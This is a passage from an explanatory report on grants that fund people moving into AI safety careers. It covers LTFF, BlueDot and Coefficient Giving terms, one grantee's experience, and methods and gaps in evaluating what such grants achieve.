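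Some people got several grants in a row. Nair received $1,000 in July 2022, then $5,000 in February 2023 for three more months, this time to work on an experiment proposed by the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger. Max Kaufmann received $20,000 in November 2022 for four months to pursue research and test his fit, then the nine-month grant to work with Owain Evans and others. Both of his grants paid $5,000 a month. The guest manager said the fund sometimes paid market rates after a first grant had gone well, but that 70% remained the norm.

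### Supervision and other income

The LTFF generally expected grantees to work full-time, about as hard as they would at an AI safety organisation, but checked on them very little. They had to report how they spent the money, and the fund reviewed their work in detail only if they applied for more. Someone who used six months poorly and never applied again might hear nothing more about it.

BlueDot supervises much more closely. Grantees cannot hold even a part-time job alongside the grant. Each week they send a short update on their work, the evidence they have gathered and their progress against agreed milestones. In regular check-ins, they and a BlueDot staff member decide whether to continue, change or narrow the plan. Grantees write a report at the end, and BlueDot may follow up later.

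These terms have become stricter within a year. BlueDot earlier asked grantees for weekly notes on what they had done, whom they had talked to and what they had learned, and for a longer conversation every three months. It now asks more about output.

Closer supervision should catch a failing plan sooner, and it gives a funder less reason to rely on low pay to put off people who want an easy income. But it takes a lot of staff time. Spending 20 minutes a week on each of 30 current grantees takes ten hours a week, about the most that an LTFF manager generally gave to all their fund work. The LTFF could not have done this for hundreds of grantees without hiring. Milestones can also push someone to finish a project they have already learned is not useful. BlueDot says it expects plans to change, so it would be sensible for milestones to be decisions ("by month three, choose between policy and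 engineering") as often as finished products.

Funders also need a rule for when a grantee starts earning money elsewhere. BlueDot asks for any remaining funds back if the grantee finds a full-time job. Coefficient Giving's *Educational Scholarship Guidelines* set out more detailed defaults, including a separate policy for independent study and career transitions:

- A grantee who takes a full-time job returns the share of the money that covers the remaining time.
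- A grantee who joins a paid programme pauses the grant and finishes it afterwards, normally with no more than six months of delay in total.
- A grantee who takes part-time work extends the grant by a week for every 40 hours of that work, with no extra money.
- A grantee may not normally take money from another funder for the same purpose over the same period, unless that funder confirms that it means to top up the grant.

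In Coefficient Giving's example, someone has a $30,000 grant for six months of full-time study and works 20 hours a week at a job in the last two months. They can study for a seventh month or return $5,000. These rules seem better for grantees than a ban on part-time work, which could stop someone from taking a useful trial at an organisation. The rules also mean that joining a programme like MATS costs the grantee nothing.

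### How Bailey's grant went

Bailey had worked as a software engineer for about three and a half years, including a year and a half at Amazon, and had almost no experience in machine learning. An organisation called AI Safety Support helped him draw up a study plan, and he then asked for criticism of it from people at labs where he hoped to work. They saved him a lot of time. He had thought he needed a full course in linear algebra before touching PyTorch, a standard tool for building AI models, but this was "very far from true". AI Safety Support also handled administration. It gave him a card for tutoring and computing costs, which made that money tax-free, and he did not have to worry about withholding tax during the year.

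Bailey intended to do about 25 hours of concentrated work a week and managed about 20, with individual weeks ranging from 15 to 30. A funder who counted hours would have seen a shortfall of a fifth, on a grant that was supposed to be full-time. Bailey felt guilty about the hours but was happy with the results. In five months he reproduced several reinforcement learning algorithms, which train a model through reward, and built a transformer, the type of model behind modern chatbots, from scratch. The ARENA training course used his explanation of one algorithm as teaching material. Few people can do 40 hours of hard study a week, so 20 to 25 is probably a realistic target for others.

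The most useful part of Bailey's plan was the significant time he had set aside for a subfield that he would choose later. After a couple of months on reinforcement learning, he saw that transformers mattered more and switched to them. He thinks he probably would not have got into MATS if he hadn't been able to change course.

MATS paid its own stipend, and part of the programme fell within the five months. If Bailey had counted that time towards his LTFF grant, he would have been paid twice for the same work. On AI Safety Support's advice, he decided that he still owed the fund six to eight weeks of study. He would do this after MATS, and would repay the money only if a better opportunity came up first. Coefficient Giving's rules would have required almost exactly the same thing.

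The next year went less smoothly, as Bailey recounts in *Reflections on my first year of AI safety research*. He had aimed to get into MATS rather than to do any particular research, and did not get much done there. He could choose Owain Evans or Beth Barnes as his mentor. He turned down Barnes, who worked on evaluations (tests of whether AI models can do dangerous things), because he doubted that governments or labs would act on the results. After MATS he moved into interpretability and tried for another place on the programme, but fell behind his partner in a two-week trial project and gave up. He concluded that interpretability research did not suit him, but he had already accepted six months' funding to do it.

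The project was with Joseph Bloom, on the decision transformers that Larsen had been so keen to fund. Bailey struggled to put in the hours because he did not know how to get started and was reluctant to ask Bloom for help, though at first he thought he had a general productivity problem. Eventually they agreed that Bloom would do the analysis and Bailey would do engineering tasks that Bloom had been putting off. This made Bailey useful to the project, but he still wanted to leave the subfield.

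Bailey's first grant left the subfield open, so he could change direction as he learned. The second tied him to a kind of research he already suspected was wrong for him, and he took a while to find a role that worked. A check-in after the first month might have helped him find one sooner. But the money kept him in the field while the case for working on evaluations grew stronger. GPT-4 came out, AI companies committed to outside testing, and the British government put £100 million into a taskforce on AI safety. Bailey applied for jobs in evaluations, got far in the hiring process at Apollo Research, and then accepted an offer from the taskforce. According to MATS's *Jay Bailey*, he has since left the government's AI Security Institute, which grew out of the taskforce, for Arcadia Impact.

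Bailey also decided in advance that he would leave the field if he could not get a job in it and failed twice to get funding. He never had to use this rule, but it limited how long he would go on, and it meant that one bad project was not a reason to quit. It also relied on the judgement of employers and funders, which is probably more reliable than how someone feels after a bad month. However, funders' decisions depend on how much money they have. Two rejections in 2021 would have been much stronger evidence about an applicant than two in late 2023, when the LTFF was turning down strong candidates. Someone who adopts a rule like this should ask each funder how close the application came, though some may not answer.

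## Checking what the grants achieved

Jay Bailey got a job in AI safety after his grants, but he might have got a similar job without them, perhaps a year later. To learn what a grant achieved, a funder needs to know where the grantee works some years afterwards, how soon they got there, and what happened to similar applicants it rejected. No funder of runway grants appears to have published such a comparison.

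### Comparing grantees with near misses

In *Do AI safety talent programmes work*, Thomas-Walters (2026) looked for comparisons of this kind at 17 fellowships, courses and other programmes, including MATS and BlueDot, and found none. Programmes that discussed what would have happened without them had only asked their own participants. Only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their figures. The audit did not cover grants to individuals, but funders of those grants could use the method that Thomas-Walters recommends.

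The method is to compare applicants who only just got in with those who only just missed. Assessors can usually tell strong applicants from weak ones, but near the cutoff their ranking is close to a coin toss. People on either side of it should therefore be similar on average. If noticeably more of the accepted group work full-time on AI safety 18 months later, the programme or grant probably made the difference. An evaluator can find most of these jobs on LinkedIn without a survey, and can also compare how long each group took to find one. (The funder would need the applicants' consent or another legal basis for using their scores in this way.)

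The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) had unusually good data for checking what its grants achieved. When it raised its funding bar in November 2022, it had probably already funded dozens of people that year whose scores fell between the old bar and the new one. It could have compared them with applicants who got the same scores a few months later but were not funded. But money became scarcer across the field at the same time, so the later group might have done worse even if LTFF's grants made no difference.

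Small samples are a bigger problem. Suppose 20 of 40 grantees enter the field, compared with 12 of 40 near misses. The apparent effect is 20 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about -1 to +41 points, so the grants might have had no effect. With 200 people in each group and the same percentages, the interval narrows to about 11 to 29 points. At $40,000 a grant, the cost of each additional person entering the field could still be anywhere from about $140,000 to $370,000. Few funders make 200 runway grants, so Thomas-Walters's suggestion that programmes pool their data makes sense for runway grants too.

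A commenter who had worked with ML4Good, which runs AI safety courses, objected that a course exists mainly for its best few participants, and that comparing participants with applicants who narrowly missed a place cannot show what the course did for those few. When another commenter raised a similar worry, Thomas-Walters answered that the best applicants are also the most likely to have entered the field anyway. For a funder deciding whether to make ten more grants, the people near the cutoff are the ones who matter. But if one exceptional grantee accounts for most of a fund's value, and entered the field because of the grant, a comparison of people near the cutoff will miss most of what the fund achieved.

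Ryan Kidd, who directs MATS, argued against a commenter's more drastic proposal to choose among good applicants at random. He said that mentors volunteer their time and want the best people, and that the results would take 6 to 18 months when the field may have only a few years. These are reasonable objections to randomising, but looking up past applicants would not deprive anyone of a place.

Even a good comparison doesn't show whether someone equally good would have filled the job a grantee took. Thomas-Walters suggests asking hiring managers who the other finalists were and what they would have done without the person they hired.

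### What success stories leave out

Marius Hobbhahn, who founded the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, started doing safety research in 2022 with an LTFF grant. In Bergal (2026), *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, he calls such personal grants "super important". He says they settled his worries about money and a stable career, and that having someone else bet on him motivated him.

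However, Hobbhahn had received a book about AI risk in his first week of university in 2015, and he took a master's and began a PhD in machine learning to prepare for safety work. He says that Apollo "definitely wouldn't exist without MATS", and credits the people who encouraged him and the donors who supplied the starting capital. If the LTFF, MATS and those donors each counted Apollo as their achievement, together they would count it three times.

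A fund could collect true success stories even if its grants had no effect, because some grantees would have entered the field without the money. Bergal quotes a former recipient of a Coefficient Giving career grant who would probably have got into AI governance work anyway, but became useful "much faster" with the grant and a fellowship. That is a real benefit, but the recipient cannot say how much of it came from the grant.

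In 2020 and 2023, Coefficient Giving surveyed people who worked on catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, partly to evaluate its own grants. In 2023, 60% of respondents named a programme or organisation funded by Bergal's team as one of the four biggest influences on their careers. University groups were named most often, by 25% of 329 respondents. Only 4% named Coefficient Giving itself, and the LTFF does not appear in the published list, which includes influences named by as few as five people.

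This is weak evidence against runway grants, since someone who first hears about AI safety at university may still need money to move into it years later. Bergal acknowledges that the survey is biased because some respondents came through organisations that do this kind of work, and they knew which funder was asking. The survey also provides little evidence about people who took a grant and left, because it looked for people who were in the field or promising. A manager at EA Funds who had helped design the survey said in the discussion of *Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund March 2024* that it did not replace publishing evaluations of the fund's own grants.

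### Sempere's review of early LTFF grants

The fullest public check on the LTFF's grants came from an outsider. Nuño Sempere, in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021), looked up the people and organisations that the fund had supported in its November 2018 and April 2019 rounds, at least two years after they got the money. Sempere searched for each of them briefly on Google and two online forums, followed up with a few, and judged the results against what one might have expected from the grant:

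| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---:|---:|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

Sempere described this as a success rate of 30 to 40% and found it intuitively disappointing, but thought it might mean that the fund was taking about the right amount of risk. In the table, however, 11 of the 23 grants (48%) did at least as well as expected, and they received 41% of the money.

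Leaving out the six grants with very little information raises the rate to 11 of 17, or 65%. That figure is fair only if those six succeeded about as often as the rest. The rate is 48% if all six failed and 74% if all six succeeded. Sempere at first took silence as a sign of failure, but follow-up showed that some grantees had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find. Sempere also left out five grants worth $195,000 because of a perceived conflict of interest. If those are included, the rate could be anywhere from 39% to 79%.

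The verdicts are also one person's quick judgements, made without seeing the applications. Only two are public. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI alignment, received $39,000. The reviewer judged that he did better than expected because his average views per video rose from about 20,000 to 107,000. Vyacheslav Matyuhin received $50,000 for a community centre in Moscow. The reviewer judged that it did as well as expected, relying largely on Matyuhin's own account. Neither man was learning a new field. Only one of all the grants reviewed was for upskilling, so the review can't be used to estimate a success rate for runway grants.

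Sempere found that grantees seemed to do significantly better if they had already done the kind of work they proposed. Sempere thought this suggested a model in which people first do the work for free, show that they can do it, and get paid later, but noted that the model has tradeoffs. The most obvious is that it favours people with savings or spare time, while runway grants exist largely for people who have neither.

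The finding may also partly reflect the method, since experienced people tend to have a larger online presence, which makes their successes easier to find. A higher success rate also doesn't mean the money made more difference. Suppose 80% of experienced grantees succeed, but 70% would have succeeded without a grant, while 40% of newcomers succeed and 20% would have without one. The average grant to a newcomer would then add twice as much, even though newcomers fail far more often. Sempere's review had no comparison group, so its data cannot show whether anything like this is true.

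The head of EA Funds at the time welcomed the review and raised the idea of paying $2,000 each for more reviews, but worried that payment might tempt reviewers to write what the fund wanted to hear.

### The evaluation the LTFF promised

In 2023, a reader of the LTFF's payout report asked what fraction of upskilling grantees were doing useful work in the field several years later, to help decide whether to recommend this path to others. The fund replied that it had nothing public, but was conducting retrospective evaluations and would look at upskilling grants in particular. It expected to publish the results eventually, was trying to work with outside groups to reduce bias, and hoped to have more concrete data to share "in a few months' time".

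The fund's "lightweight" internal checks suggested that the grants often helped people progress faster and get into valuable work, though not always in the area they had studied. The fund didn't say how many grantees it had checked, what counted as valuable or what it thought they would have done without the grants. It also said at first that it had made such grants for only one or two years, but a reader then pointed to its 2019 grant to Orpheus Lummis.

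The LTFF seems never to have published the evaluation. Its next payout report, by Zhang and colleagues, gives outcomes for a few highlighted grants. Gabriel Mukobi, whose master's degree the fund supported, produced several publications, got into four of the six PhD programmes he applied to, and finished early enough to leave some of the money unspent. These are good results, but Mukobi already had perfect grades from Stanford. He said the grant let him study and do research instead of taking part-time jobs, and that probably describes its effect better than the PhD offers do.

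The report also shows that research can be hard to judge after the fact. The fund had paid Logan Smith $40,000 every six months for two years, and Smith's team found a way to pick out interpretable features inside language models. Zhang thought this line of work, by independent researchers and by Anthropic, was among the most meaningful safety research of 2023. A senior researcher who saw a draft strongly disagreed and thought Anthropic's similar work was much more valuable. Two assessors would agree on whether someone has a job in the field, though that is a cruder measure.

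Parikh's August 2026 post announcing the fund's closing, *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, did not mention the evaluation. By then, about four years had passed since the 2022 upskilling grants, so the fund could have answered the reader's question.

### What BlueDot and Coefficient Giving publish

Neither of the two main current funders publishes outcome figures for its career grants. BlueDot reports how much it has awarded and to how many people, but not how many have finished or what they do now. Its programme is new, so useful figures may not exist yet. It requires reports from grantees, which should eventually provide figures it can publish.

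BlueDot's record with its courses is less encouraging. According to Thomas-Walters, it advertised that 25% of graduates land "impactful roles within six months" without defining such roles or explaining how it had reached the figure. A claim this vague about career grants would be almost useless to an applicant.

Open Philanthropy published the total for its career grants from 2022 to 2024 but did not report their outcomes. According to Kidd, the funder has done several detailed internal studies of MATS that it never released, and it may have done the same for individuals. After a 2026 funding round for organisations that help people change careers, Coefficient Giving, as Open Philanthropy is now called, said that applicants varied widely in how they tracked outcomes and that it was considering a project to set clearer standards. It could also apply those standards to its own career grants.

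### Public reports and privacy

The LTFF once required a public report on every grant. As chair, Bergal pushed to end this requirement, and the fund announced in Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, *July 2021*, that reports were now optional. In the last months of 2021, two of 34 grantees opted out, according to Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, *December 2021*. From January 2022 to April 2023, 52 grantees opted out, who received $1.41 million in total. In the next eleven months, 13 grantees who received $529,819 had no public report, and another 25 who received $790,251 were reported anonymously. These 38 grantees received roughly a quarter of the money the fund paid out in those eleven months.

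In *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, Bergal describes this as a tradeoff. Detailed public reports help everyone learn, but making them optional attracts good applicants who want privacy and leaves managers more time for grants. Bergal thought making them optional was worth it for the LTFF, but accepted that others might disagree. Bergal had also stopped requiring detailed payout reports, hoping managers would write up grants on their own, but later concluded that this would never happen without encouragement.

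Privacy matters most for the people whom runway grants are meant to help. A fund manager said that some grantees did not want to be publicly linked to effective altruism for the sake of a small grant. The manager was particularly sympathetic to those who were very early in their careers and unsure of their plans. A public record that someone spent six months trying AI safety and gave up could also put off a later employer. Sempere kept most of the 2021 verdicts private because they might have been wrong and because most of the people who failed had taken sensible risks.

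Donors also have reasons to want openness. *Review of past grants*, a 2024 forum post, complained that EA Funds published its grants but not their results. Its main example was a $100,000 LTFF grant for a video game about a problem in AI safety. Almost two years later, the post's author could find no trace of the game online. Rebecca Kagan, the former manager who criticised the fund's reliance on personal networks, said one reason for not returning was that money moved mainly within existing social circles "with relatively little supervision". Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to notice when grants made this way go wrong.

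Zhang also turned slightly against anonymous grants, suspecting that some grantees asked for anonymity only because public funding can be annoying, though another manager disagreed. As a compromise, a reader proposed allowing anonymity freely for small grants and junior people but expecting more openness as the sums grow. Most of the anonymous grants in the 2023 report were for $30,000 or less, but most of the anonymous money was in larger ones, so this rule would protect most of the people while revealing where most of the money went.

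Another manager suggested letting donors restrict their money to public grants, but this would be less practical. If 10% of the fund's spending went to anonymous grants and 80% of donations carried the restriction, half of the unrestricted donations would go to anonymous grants.

Grantmakers also argue that careful review is too expensive for small grants. Responding to the complaint about the video game, an LTFF manager pointed out that the fund's average grant was about $40,000, while GiveWell, which evaluates global health charities, made grants averaging over $5 million, so nobody should expect the same rigour from both. This is a good argument against fully investigating each grant, but not against looking people up. Spending an hour on each of the 263 grants that the fund made in the year to March 2023 would take a full-time researcher less than seven weeks. At $50 an hour, it would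 cost about $13,000, or 0.14% of the $9.1 million that the fund gave away.

A funder can publish how many grantees and narrowly rejected applicants work in AI safety after 18 months without naming anyone or describing individual careers.

### Outside assessment of the fund

The charity adviser Giving What We Can assessed the LTFF in 2023 and recommended it to donors in *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators*. It found that the fund had strong applicants and a good basic process for choosing among them. The adviser knew of no clearly better option for donors in the area, but wanted the fund to record its reasons for grants more often and in more depth. The assessors spent about ten working days on each organisation they reviewed, including planning, and the LTFF was not set up for outside evaluation. They judged how the fund made decisions, so their recommendation is not evidence that upskilling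 grants worked.

The recommendation ended with the fund, because its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, has a different scope and a new team. According to Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*, the new fund has agreed to an evaluation in early 2027, when there should be some grants to examine. Parikh decided against passing on the old name for a similar reason, arguing that the LTFF's track record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people. He is advising the new team, so it can draw on some of what the old managers learned. Other funders, and people deciding whether to leave a job for six months of study, have little more than the payout reports to go on.
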